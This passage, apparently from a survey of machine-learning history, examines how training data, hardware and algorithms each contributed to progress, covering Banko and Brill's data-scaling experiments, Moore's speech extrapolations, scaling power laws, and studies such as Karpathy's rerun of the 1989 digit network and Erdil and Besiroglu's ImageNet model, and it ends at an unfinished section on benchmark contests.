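The companion paper covers five learners, and their ranking changed with the amount of data. The memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The worst learner trained on about 20 million words outperformed the best learner trained on one million. Researchers at the time often published small improvements on one another's results, using training sets of a million words or less, and Banko and Brill saw no reason to think such rankings would hold on larger ones.

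Combining learners also stopped helping as the training sets grew. When one learner was wrong, another was right 26% of the time at a million words, but 16% of the time at a billion. Letting three learners vote gave the best results on very small training sets, made little difference beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest sets. The gains from more data required more memory, because the learned models grew steadily with the training text.

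### Labels supplied by a program

Few tasks come with a billion free labels, so Banko and Brill estimated the cost of labeling the part of speech of every word in a billion-word text. A program would label the words first, and a person would then take five seconds to check each label and 15 seconds to correct a wrong one. If the program were 95% accurate, this would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. A perfect method of finding the program's mistakes would reduce the cost to about $2 million.

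Active learning saves labour by having people label only the most useful examples. Banko and Brill trained ten naive Bayes classifiers on different random samples of a million labelled words, ran them on unlabelled text, and looked for the gaps on which the classifiers disagreed most. Choosing only those gaps gave too many hard cases, so they chose half of each batch at random. With the same number of labels, this method was more accurate than taking examples as they came, and its advantage grew with the amount of unlabelled text available.

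In the cheaper method, the ten classifiers labelled the rest of the text without human help. Whenever all ten agreed, the researchers accepted their answer as correct and added the labelled example to the training set. They reported results for two pairs of words.

| Training data | then / than | among / between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million labelled words | 96.24% | 81.83% |
| plus 5 million, automatically labelled | 95.88% | 83.13% |
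| plus 10 million | 96.20% | 83.35% |
| plus 100 million | 97.15% | 82.70% |
| plus 500 million | 95.88% | 82.48% |
| 1 billion correctly labelled words | 98.78% | 90.21% |

For "then" and "than", the automatic labels did not help at first, then raised accuracy by almost a percentage point, and finally left it slightly lower than with the million labelled words alone. For "among" and "between", accuracy peaked earlier and ended a little above where it started. Even at their best, the automatic labels gave about a third of the gain from correct labels for the first pair and less than a fifth for the second.

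Banko and Brill thought the decline was due to a biased sample. The gaps on which ten similar classifiers agree are mostly easy ones, so the added training data contains few hard examples. Even when the classifiers agreed unanimously, their answer was correct only 87% of the time on the four most frequent pairs. Accepting every automatic label, whether or not the classifiers agreed, was much worse. With 500 million words, it reduced accuracy on "among" and "between" to 53%, close to chance.

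The results show that the number of examples is a poor measure of how useful a dataset is when nobody has checked the labels. They cover two pairs of words and one kind of classifier, so they don't establish that adding automatically labeled examples always stops helping.

### Errors that more text would not correct

Banko and Brill also examined a sample of winnow's remaining mistakes after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that had never appeared near that gap in training, so more text could correct them. In another 42%, the nearby words were not enough to identify the right word, and a program would have needed information about the grammar or meaning of the whole sentence. One example was a sentence about transport departments that "evaluate weather reports". The remaining 1% were mistakes in the newspaper.

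If the sample is typical, winnow would still make more than two-fifths of the errors it made at a billion words even with unlimited text, because its features leave out the information it needs. The line on the logarithmic graph therefore had to bend somewhere beyond a billion words, although the measured part showed no sign of this.

### Moore's extrapolation for speech

Speech researchers had a saying that "there's no data like more data". In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), Roger Moore of the British company 20/20 Speech asked how much would be enough, and compared the hours of speech used to train a recogniser with the hours a person hears.

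Moore combined several rough figures to estimate how much speech people hear. One study put the speech directed at a young baby at about 20 minutes a day. An American study that recorded 42 families for an hour a month implied about 800 hours a year for a child of two or three. For adults, Moore assumed two hours a day of listening in conversation and another 3.7 hours of radio and television. From these figures, he estimated that a two-year-old has heard about 1,000 hours of speech, a ten-year-old 10,000 and an 80-year-old 150,000. The estimate for age ten matters because children can recognise speech well by then.

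For machines, Moore used the results of Lamel and colleagues, who had trained a broadcast news recogniser on different amounts of speech. With accurate transcripts, the word error rate (wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken) fell from 53.1% for 0.2 hours of training speech to 33.3% for one hour, 20.7% for 33 hours, 19.1% for 67 and 18.0% for 123.

These points looked to Moore like a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours, and he extended it. At 10,000 hours, the amount of speech a ten-year-old has heard, the error would still be between 10% and 20%. To approach zero, the recogniser would need 600,000 to 800,000 hours. An earlier set of results from the same researchers gave an estimate of three to ten million hours, or up to 70 human lifetimes. Machines at the time made about ten times as many errors as human listeners. Moore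 concluded that collecting more data would not close this gap, and that researchers needed methods that learned more from each hour.

His upper figure of 800,000 hours is easy to reproduce. As the data grew 3.7-fold, from 33 to 123 hours, the error fell by 2.7 points, or 4.7 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, removing the remaining 18 points would take 3.8 more tenfold increases, which comes to about 800,000 hours. But extrapolating from earlier parts of the same curve gives very different figures.

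| Part of the curve | Fall in error per tenfold increase | Hours at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1 hour | 28.3 points | 15 |
| 1 to 33 hours | 8.3 points | about 10,000 |
| 33 to 123 hours | 4.7 points | about 800,000 |

Extrapolating from the first two measurements would have predicted perfect recognition after 15 hours of speech, but the error after 33 hours was still 20.7%. Extrapolating from the measurements up to 33 hours would have suggested that the machine needed the same amount of speech as a ten-year-old child has heard. The curve continues to flatten within the last segment. Between 67 and 123 hours, the error fell by about 4.2 points per tenfold increase in data, which raises the estimate for perfect recognition to 2.5 million hours, though a difference this small could be noise.

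The error rate cannot keep falling in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If 800,000 hours gave no errors, extending the line to eight million hours would give an error rate of minus 4.7%. The actual rate would also stay above zero, since some recorded words are too mumbled or ambiguous for anyone to transcribe with certainty.

A power law, in which each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the error, avoids the straight line's impossible result. Fitted to the same two points, at 33 and 123 hours, it gives a reduction of about 22% per tenfold increase. The two curves are close at 10,000 hours, where the straight line gives an error of 9% and the power law 11%. At 800,000 hours, the line gives zero and the power law 7%. The measurements stop at 123 hours, too early to show which curve is right.

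The comparison with children is also weak because the recogniser learned from more than audio. It had a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to follow one another, trained on more than a billion words of text. At Moore's speaking rate of 120 words a minute, hearing a billion words would take about 139,000 hours, nearly as much as the 80-year-old has heard. In a version of the experiment with automatically transcribed speech, Lamel and colleagues found that cutting the text to 1.8 million words raised the error after 135 hours of audio from 23.4% to 37.4%.

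Moore pointed out that children learn without transcripts. They also see what people are talking about, and he thought that learning the connections between sights and sounds made their task harder. Seeing might equally make the task easier, since a child who can see a dog has a good clue to the word.

Automatic transcripts worked better here than automatic labels had for Banko and Brill. The error kept falling, from 37.3% with four hours of automatically transcribed speech to 23.4% with 135 hours. This is probably because the language model added knowledge that the recordings did not contain, whereas Banko and Brill's automatic labels came only from the classifiers being trained. But the experiment also covered a small range of data sizes, and Banko and Brill's accuracy on "then" and "than" did not decline until they had added several hundred times their original data.

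### Deep Speech 2 and Whisper

Moore's first version of the forecast, published two years earlier in *There's No Data Like More Data*, predicted a 12% error rate at 10,000 hours of speech, the amount a ten-year-old has heard. In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu described Deep Speech 2, a neural network trained on roughly that much English speech. Its error was well below Moore's range of 10% to 20% on clear recordings of people reading aloud, but within or above that range on noisy recordings and some strong accents. Baidu also trained it on smaller portions of the data and found that each tenfold increase in data removed a roughly constant fraction of the errors, as a power law would.

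OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings in many languages, with transcripts found on the web. This is close to the amount at which the straight line reached zero errors, but Whisper still makes mistakes. OpenAI found that the last large increase in data improved English recognition very little.

The later results are not a clean test of Moore's extrapolation. He extrapolated the performance of one type of recogniser on broadcast news, and nobody trained that recogniser on 10,000 or 800,000 hours of broadcasts. The later systems used different methods, recordings and tests. His estimates of the hours required were much less reliable than they looked, but his advice was good, since researchers made much of their later progress by changing the method as well as adding data.

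### Translation with two trillion words

In a 2005 talk, Franz Och of Google showed translation researchers a bar chart of translation quality against the amount of training text. Quality rose with every bar, up to more than a trillion words. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) describe the alarm in the room in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, drawing on the memory of one of them who was there. Academics expected to lose their grants, and doctoral students questioned the purpose of their dissertations.

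Och's measure was BLEU, which compares a machine translation with one made by a person. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the formula:

BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × e^(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the machine translation that also occur in the human one, and wₙ is the weight given to each sequence length. The first factor penalises short translations, where r is the length of the human translation and c is the length of the machine translation. A machine translation half as long as the human one loses 63% of its score. The highest possible score is 1, which only a translation identical to the human one gets.

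On Och's chart, each doubling of the amount of text raised the BLEU score by the same amount. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) confirms the pattern for statistical translation, both for sentences paired with their translations and for text in a single language. Text in a single language helps because the system learns from it what a fluent sentence looks like, and it is far easier to find than translations.

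*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described a system that counted n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words, in up to two trillion words of text and stored as many as 300 billion different ones. Most longer sequences never occur even in a very large collection, but a program must not treat them all as impossible. The standard solution, Kneser-Ney smoothing, moves some probability from sequences the program has seen to ones it hasn't, using careful adjustments that require a lot of computation at this scale. Brants and colleagues used a cruder method they called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence is missing, the program drops its first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty. With more training text, the quality of this method approached that of Kneser-Ney smoothing.

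The kind of training text matters too. The same 2017 paper compares translation systems trained on different collections, using a German sentence from film subtitles that means "Look around you". A neural system trained on subtitles translated it correctly, but one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", and one trained on legal texts produced gibberish. An older statistical system also did badly on the same material, but it left some German words untranslated, which makes the failure easier to notice. A learning curve does not reveal this problem if the test text resembles the training text.

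### The argument for simple models and large data

In 2009, Halevy and colleagues argued from results like these that language researchers should stop looking for elegant theories and use large amounts of data to capture the detail. Physicists can describe much of nature with short equations, but a grammar of English takes more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) observed that speech recognition and translation had succeeded first even though they are harder than sorting documents or labelling parts of speech. People already transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, which produces examples to learn from, but nobody labels parts of speech unless a researcher pays for it. Writing knowledge down by hand is even more expensive, and one project to encode a chemistry textbook had cost $10,000 per page.

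Halevy and colleagues also defended memorisation. Translation systems of the time relied mainly on huge tables of phrases, and their designers added a general rule only where it worked better than looking up the phrase. There are infinitely many possible sentences, but people care about a limited number of distinctions, and Halevy and colleagues suggested that a billion or so examples might cover most of those distinctions for many tasks. Their best illustration was a program that James Hays and Alexei Efros wrote to fill holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. With the same algorithm, it worked poorly when it had thousands of pictures to choose from and quite well when it had millions.

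This approach turns Cover and Hart's theorem into a research programme, in the hope that an obtainable amount of data will be enough, although the theorem assumes an unlimited amount. It was enough for some tasks, but the researchers chose successes as their examples, and the examples come from Google, which had the data and the computers. The article does not report an experiment that trained both elaborate and simple models on the large dataset.

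Xiangxin Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of more data on object detection in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, a study from the mid-2010s. Their first detectors used templates that matched hand-designed edge features in photographs, and accuracy soon levelled off as the researchers added examples and templates. Another kind of detector, which could assemble new templates from shared parts, did better with the same edge features. The limit therefore came from how the first detectors combined their features rather than from a lack of photographs. Zhu and colleagues expected the largest gains to come from better representations and from algorithms that could make use of large datasets.

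The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Halevy and colleagues recommended models that grow with the data and keep its rare cases, and a phrase table does grow. The detectors that levelled off could not use the additional data. The remaining dispute is whether memorising is enough once the model can grow. In translation it was not, and neural networks replaced phrase tables in the 2010s. *Infini-gram* (2024) revived n-gram counting with a trillion words and sequences of any length, but its developers used it to improve neural language models, which it did not replace.

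According to Saphra and colleagues, the effort to build syntax and meaning into statistical translation produced no lasting inventions. Google's statistical system still translated by looking up phrases when neural networks replaced it.

### Power laws

In 2017 two groups tested the effect of more data on deep networks over a much wider range. Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained networks on hundreds of millions of photographs with automatically generated labels, many of them wrong, and found that performance on several vision tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of photographs. Noise in the labels had stopped the improvement in Banko and Brill's experiment, but it did not do so here.

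Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Each followed the same general form:

error = E + B/D^β

D is the amount of data, E is the part of the error that no amount of data removes, B sets the height of the curve, and β sets its steepness. With very little data, the networks did no better than guessing, and the power law appeared only with more data. The measured values of β were usually well below the 0.5 that classical theory suggests, and no theory predicted them.

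The smaller β is, the more data it takes to reduce the error. With β = 0.5, halving the removable error takes four times as much data. With β = 0.1, close to the value for Moore's last two points, it takes 1,024 times as much. A better method therefore saves more data when β is small. If a new design reduces the removable error by a fifth, matching that improvement with data alone would take about 1.6 times as much data with β = 0.5, and more than nine times as much with β = 0.1. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs usually lowered the whole curve without changing its steepness. Moore had hoped for a method that would change the slope, but lowering the curve achieves much of what he wanted.

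The later measurements support Halevy and colleagues on one point, that useful gains continue far beyond the dataset sizes researchers were used to. They also support Zhu and colleagues, because the gains continued for networks large enough to make use of the data, and Hestness and colleagues had to enlarge their networks as the training sets grew.

Later work on language models put the size of the network into the formula:

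L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the test loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the next word, and N is the number of weights. The three terms correspond closely to parts of the older theory, E to the Bayes error, the second term to approximation error and the third to estimation error. With a fixed N, more data cannot bring the loss below E + A/N^α. Saphra and colleagues see the growth of language models since 2020 as a repeat of what happened in translation after 2005. They write that every computing budget has its own best amount of data, and that either computing power or the supply of text can become the limit.

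Och's chart and a 2020 graph of language models have also been described as showing much the same relationship, but their shapes differ in the way that mattered for Moore. Och's score rises by equal steps with each doubling of the data and would eventually pass the maximum of 1, while the loss in the 2020 graph falls by a constant fraction and never reaches zero.

Whether the curve is smooth also depends on what researchers measure. Saphra and colleagues suggest that the field has, in effect, chosen measures that improve steadily with scale. Test loss and averages over many tests behave this way. Some other measures get worse before they get better as networks grow, and some vary more between training runs of the same network than between networks of different sizes. Averaging over many tests can hide both patterns.

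## Studies that separate hardware, data and algorithms

A learning curve shows how a program's performance changes with more data when the program stays the same. Between the 1980s and 2016, hardware, data and algorithms all changed, so researchers have to estimate how much each contributed to the improvement in retrospect, by rerunning old networks or by fitting a statistical model to published results.

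### Why the inputs are hard to separate

LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware". The early perceptron's weights were potentiometers turned by electric motors, so building the machine and choosing the learning method were almost the same task.

Faster hardware also leads to better algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reprinted an email in which LeCun explained AlexNet's success. He wrote that an efficient GPU program made each training run short enough for the team to spend eight months trying out tricks. On a slower machine, they would have tried far fewer. Counting the gains from those tricks as algorithmic progress therefore leaves out the GPUs' role in finding them.

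Some algorithms are faster than the alternatives only on large datasets. If one method needs N² steps to process N examples and another needs 1,000 × N, the second takes ten times as long with 100 examples but is 1,000 times faster with a million. Whether the second method is an improvement therefore depends on the size of the dataset.

For some problems, researchers can separate the effects of hardware and algorithms by running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes how Thorsten Koch and colleagues did this with optimisation programs. Over about twenty years, computers had become about 20 times faster, while algorithms had become about 9 times faster on one class of problem and about 50 times faster on another. The comparison works because both programs give the same answer and only the time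 differs. It is less straightforward for neural networks because they also differ in how often they are wrong, and a faster chip does not change the error rate of a given training run.

### Retraining the 1989 digit network

In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 9,760 trainable parameters to recognize handwritten digits from postcodes. The training set had 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misclassified 5.0% of the 2,007 test digits.

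The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022. The original digits seem to be lost, so he used the same number of MNIST digits, shrunk to the same size. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. The same 23 passes through the training set took 90 seconds on a laptop's ordinary processor, about 3,000 times faster than in 1989, and the error was 4.09%. He then added modern methods one by one, and separately tried a larger training set.

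| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| plus a cost function designed for choosing among categories | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| plus AdamW, a newer form of gradient descent | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| plus random shifts of the digits by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| plus dropout and a simpler non-linear function | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
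| Modern methods, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples.

Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors. The improved network trained for 80 passes instead of 23, which Karpathy estimated would have taken almost 12 days in 1989, so Erdil and Besiroglu are not quite right that the improvement took no additional compute or data. More passes without the new methods had made little difference, so the new methods made the extra computing useful. Shifting the digits gave the largest single improvement and, like the distorted copies of MNIST, counts as a change to both algorithms and data.

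The run with more data also used more computation. It made 100 passes through 50,000 images, or 5 million image presentations, compared with about 168,000 in the original. At the speed of the 1989 workstation, it would have taken three months.

Karpathy also built a miniature Vision Transformer, a newer type of network that does very well on large image collections, with about as many weights and about as much arithmetic as the 1989 network. He could not get it to match the convolutional network. He noted that several other modern inventions matter only in much larger networks. His code is public, and Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) provides notebooks for students to repeat the exercise.

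### Dividing the credit

Together, modern methods and more data reduced the error from 4.09% to 1.25%, a drop of 2.84 percentage points. The share of the drop attributed to each depends on which is added first.

| Order | Credit to methods | Credit to data |
|---|---|---|
| Methods first, then data | 4.09 − 1.59 = 2.50 | 1.59 − 1.25 = 0.34 |
| Data first, then methods | 2.74 − 1.25 = 1.49 | 4.09 − 2.74 = 1.35 |
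| Average | about 2.0 | about 0.85 |

The improvement attributed to data is four times as large if the data change comes first rather than second. Both changes reduce overfitting, so whichever comes second has less of it left to remove.

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here it gives about 70% of the credit to methods and 30% to data. With three inputs, the calculation averages over all six possible orders.

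The Shapley value doesn't depend on the order in which the inputs are listed, and the shares always add up to the whole improvement. But it is a convention for splitting a joint effect, and a different starting point or end point gives different shares. The 70% in this example is also rough, because the smallest step, 0.34 points, is a difference of only about seven test digits.

### The computing needed to match AlexNet

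Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computing networks needed to reach a fixed accuracy, whereas Karpathy compared error rates. Their target was the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own version of AlexNet, which had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They counted the FLOP that each of 15 later networks, mostly in publicly available versions, used before it matched AlexNet. Some of their results follow, with ratios calculated from their figures.

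| Network | Year | Passes needed | Arithmetic per image (AlexNet = 1) | Reduction in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 10.4 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.18 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.5 | 44 |

By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law gives an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years. Hernandez and Brown credit several inventions, including residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range.

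But most of the 44-fold gain came after 2016. Among the tested networks from 2016 or earlier, GoogLeNet was the most efficient, with a 4.3-fold gain, and Moore's law gives a 4-fold gain over four years. The algorithmic and hardware gains from AlexNet to 2016 were therefore about equal by this measure.

The exact factor depends on arbitrary details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly than the standard recipes do, which often increased the measured efficiency of the later networks two- to fourfold but hardly affected their final accuracy.

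They think 44 is probably too low. Their measure starts only once a network has reached the target, so it leaves out AlexNet itself, which may have been the biggest algorithmic advance. Nobody knows how much computing the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. On the other hand, they counted only the final training run, so the total omits the computing that EfficientNet's designers used for an automated search through many possible networks.

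### A statistical model of 124 image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu collected published results for 124 networks tested on ImageNet. They used the inventors' own figures, so each design appears at the scale its inventors chose for it. Their model predicts top-1 accuracy P, the share of test images for which the program's first guess is correct:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α₂(year − 2012) + α₃ log(compute)

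D = β₁ + β₂(year − 2012) + β₃ log(images)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, C is effective compute and D is effective data. Because P is a product, more compute cannot fully make up for too little data. Erdil and Besiroglu add a random error term for the variation that the formula does not capture.

Compute and the number of images are measured relative to AlexNet, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet, as is the year term. That leaves the fitted constants, 0.889 for C and 1.783 for D. The sigmoid turns these into 0.71 and 0.86, and multiplying them gives a predicted top-1 accuracy of 61%. AlexNet's actual top-1 accuracy was about 63%.

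The year terms stand for algorithms. Nobody measured the quality of the algorithms, so any improvement over time that compute and the number of images do not explain counts as algorithmic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to the Solow residual, which economists use to estimate technical progress as the growth that measured inputs do not explain. Like any residual, the year terms also include the effects of anything else nobody measured.

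According to the fitted values, a year of better algorithms improved accuracy as much as multiplying compute by about 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the uncertainty by refitting the model to random resamples of their networks. Across the refits, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months on average, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. From 2012 to 2016, a halving time of nine months would mean a 40-fold gain. A halving time of 4 months would mean about 4,000-fold, and 25 months would mean less than 4-fold, slightly below Moore's law.

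They then used Shapley values to divide up the improvement from one network to the other in each pair. BiT-L and the ViT networks are later designs trained on many more images.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
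| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

None of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50 is attributed to data because both networks learned from the same 1.28 million images. Still, neither network could have reached its accuracy without ImageNet. If the comparison started with a network trained on the 9,000 images of Caltech-101, a large share of the progress would presumably be attributed to data. In the comparisons with later networks, less than half of the progress is attributed to algorithms and 12% to 28% to data.

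Nearly all of the algorithmic improvement came from using compute more efficiently. Algorithms account for 64.9% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50, with 59.7 points from better use of compute and 5.2 from better use of data. This is compatible with Hernandez and Brown's results. They found that much of their gain came from needing fewer passes through the data and called this data efficiency, but making fewer passes through the same images saves computation and doesn't reduce the number of images needed.

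Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they had little data. Several quite different sets of parameter values fitted it almost equally well, and without extra assumptions about plausible values, the data terms became unrealistic in about 5% of the resamples. The estimate for the years before 2016 depends heavily on later results, because most of the networks date from later years and the model assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress.

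They also criticise the method of fixing an accuracy and counting the compute needed to reach it, because the result depends on the accuracy chosen. In their model, the halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy, 6.7 months for 80% and only 0.67 months for 88%. The formula suggests that this happens because the compute an old network needs grows without limit as the target approaches the highest accuracy it can reach. Any later method that reaches the target then appears to reduce the compute enormously. With AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012, σ(D) is 0.86, so no amount of compute would take accuracy above 86%.

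The problem may be smaller at ordinary accuracies. Hernandez and Brown repeated their measurement with ResNet-50's accuracy as the target and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet. The figure of 0.67 months is the model's prediction near its ceiling, and nobody has measured it.

### Algorithmic progress in other fields

Progress in other parts of computing can help show whether algorithms usually improve this fast. Grace, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed progress in logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms would account for between a third and a half of the total.

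Grace usually took the overall improvement and subtracted a rough estimate of what hardware had contributed. For example, chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades, and about half of that seems to have come from faster computers. In factoring, records grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but people also used about 10,000 times as much computing, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from the extra computing.

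Grace did not make a split of this kind for machine learning, so her headline range is weak evidence about pattern recognition, where she found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy. Programs that work out the grammar of a sentence got 60% to 77% right in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008, though on different tests. She warned that progress can slow by one measure while speeding up by another, and accuracy is bound to level off as it nears 100%. But errors also fell more slowly over time. Even starting from the best 1989 figure, they fell by more than half in three years and then by about a third in the next sixteen. Grace also noted that some vision tasks had recently started to improve faster.

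She considered many of her estimates optimistic, because people tend to publicise problems they are making progress on. For example, one of her sources for physics simulations was a report that seemed to have been written to support funding them.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid this bias by taking their list of problems from 57 textbooks. They traced the best known algorithm for each of 113 problems through more than 1,137 research papers. For about half of the problems, algorithms had improved little or not at all, while for 14% the improvements were far larger than any possible from hardware. Progress mostly came in rare, large jumps, unlike the steady growth of Moore's law.

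Algorithms had outpaced hardware more often on larger problems, in 18% of cases for inputs of a thousand items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. Going from N² steps to N log N, for instance, cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 33 million for a billion.

Sherry and Thompson covered only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. Training a neural network gives no such guarantee, so their percentages don't apply to it directly. But their results show that gains from algorithms can depend heavily on scale, and since 2025 researchers have debated whether the same is true of neural networks.

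### The dispute over scale

The dispute concerns language models, almost entirely after 2016, but it bears on the method behind all of these estimates. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains the usual measure, the compute-equivalent gain. If an old algorithm needs three times as much compute as a new one to reach the same performance, the gain is 3. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 is a gain of this kind. The dispute is over whether one number is enough or the gain changes with the amount of compute.

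In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms for language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and removed later improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by a factor of less than 2. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, together raised it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

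They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the gap in efficiency widened with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that the switch to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better balance between network size and amount of text added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400, which is within a factor of seven of the earlier estimate. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

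This is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 budget is more than a million times the compute at which the fitted trend begins. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find better settings for large LSTMs, which would shrink the gap.

If they are right, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the old algorithm chosen for comparison. They considered a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same improvement, which doubles efficiency at any size. The series gains about 63% in efficiency a year over LSTMs but nothing over ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over those is always a factor of 2. They estimate that for training at a small scale, a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 from Moore's law.

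*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a straight line to relate a model's capability to the logarithm of its training compute. Better algorithms may shift the whole line, which gives the same benefit at every scale, or make it steeper, which gives more benefit to larger models. The paper's main estimate assumes a shift, and an appendix considers a change in slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats it as settled that the benefit depends on scale, which seems too strong for a result that rests on small networks.

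Others doubt that much of the progress should be called "algorithmic". *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, suggests that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from a few changes that depend on scale. In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared language-model designs and text collections from 2019 with those from 2025. The newer collections were larger and much more carefully filtered. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered. Still, a count of words or images misses improvements in data quality, so methods that attribute the unexplained gain to algorithms include those improvements in it.

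Scale also affects who can discover an improvement. In Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. LeCun's account of AlexNet is consistent with this finding.

For image recognition before 2016, the evidence is mixed on whether the benefit of a better design depended on scale. In Hestness and colleagues' study, improving the design usually left the steepness of the learning curve unchanged, which implies roughly the same saving at every scale. Hernandez and Brown found that GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet at every amount of training compute they plotted. But VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy AlexNet could reach, and its advantage appeared only at higher accuracies.

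## Contest records in image and speech recognition

Many of the accuracy figures in studies of hardware, data and algorithms come from contests. In a contest every team takes the same test, so a better score can't be due to easier questions. But teams usually choose their own hardware, so a record reflects both the method and the computing power behind it.

### Shared tests and hidden answers

The organisers of a contest collect inputs, have people label them, and publish a training set with its labels and a test set without them. Each team runs its program on the test inputs and sends in the answers, which the organisers compare with the withheld labels. A team therefore can't train on the test labels or leave out test inputs on which its program did badly.

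Speech laboratories used to test their programs on their own recordings, so nobody could compare their error rates. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories complained that speech researchers built systems without running proper experiments, and American government funding shrank in the following decade. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a new speech programme in the mid-1980s, it had NIST run common tests. DARPA could then compare the laboratories it funded and show its superiors how far errors had fallen. In one of the first tests, in March 1987, each laboratory transcribed 100 recorded sentences.

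By the early 1990s the organisers usually also required a controlled run. Each team entered its best system, trained on any data the team chose, and a second version for which the organisers fixed the training recordings and the language model. Differences in results between the second versions had to come from how each program analysed sound.

NIST's *The 1997 Hub-5NE Evaluation Plan* (1997), for telephone speech in Arabic, German, Mandarin and Spanish, allowed three weeks between sending out the recordings and receiving the answers, so participants had little time for tuning. Published results could still change. For its March 2000 test, NIST renamed one company's result "bbn1-bug" a day after the first release, and within a week it had added corrected runs from that company and from AT&T (NIST, 2000).

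### MNIST and PASCAL VOC

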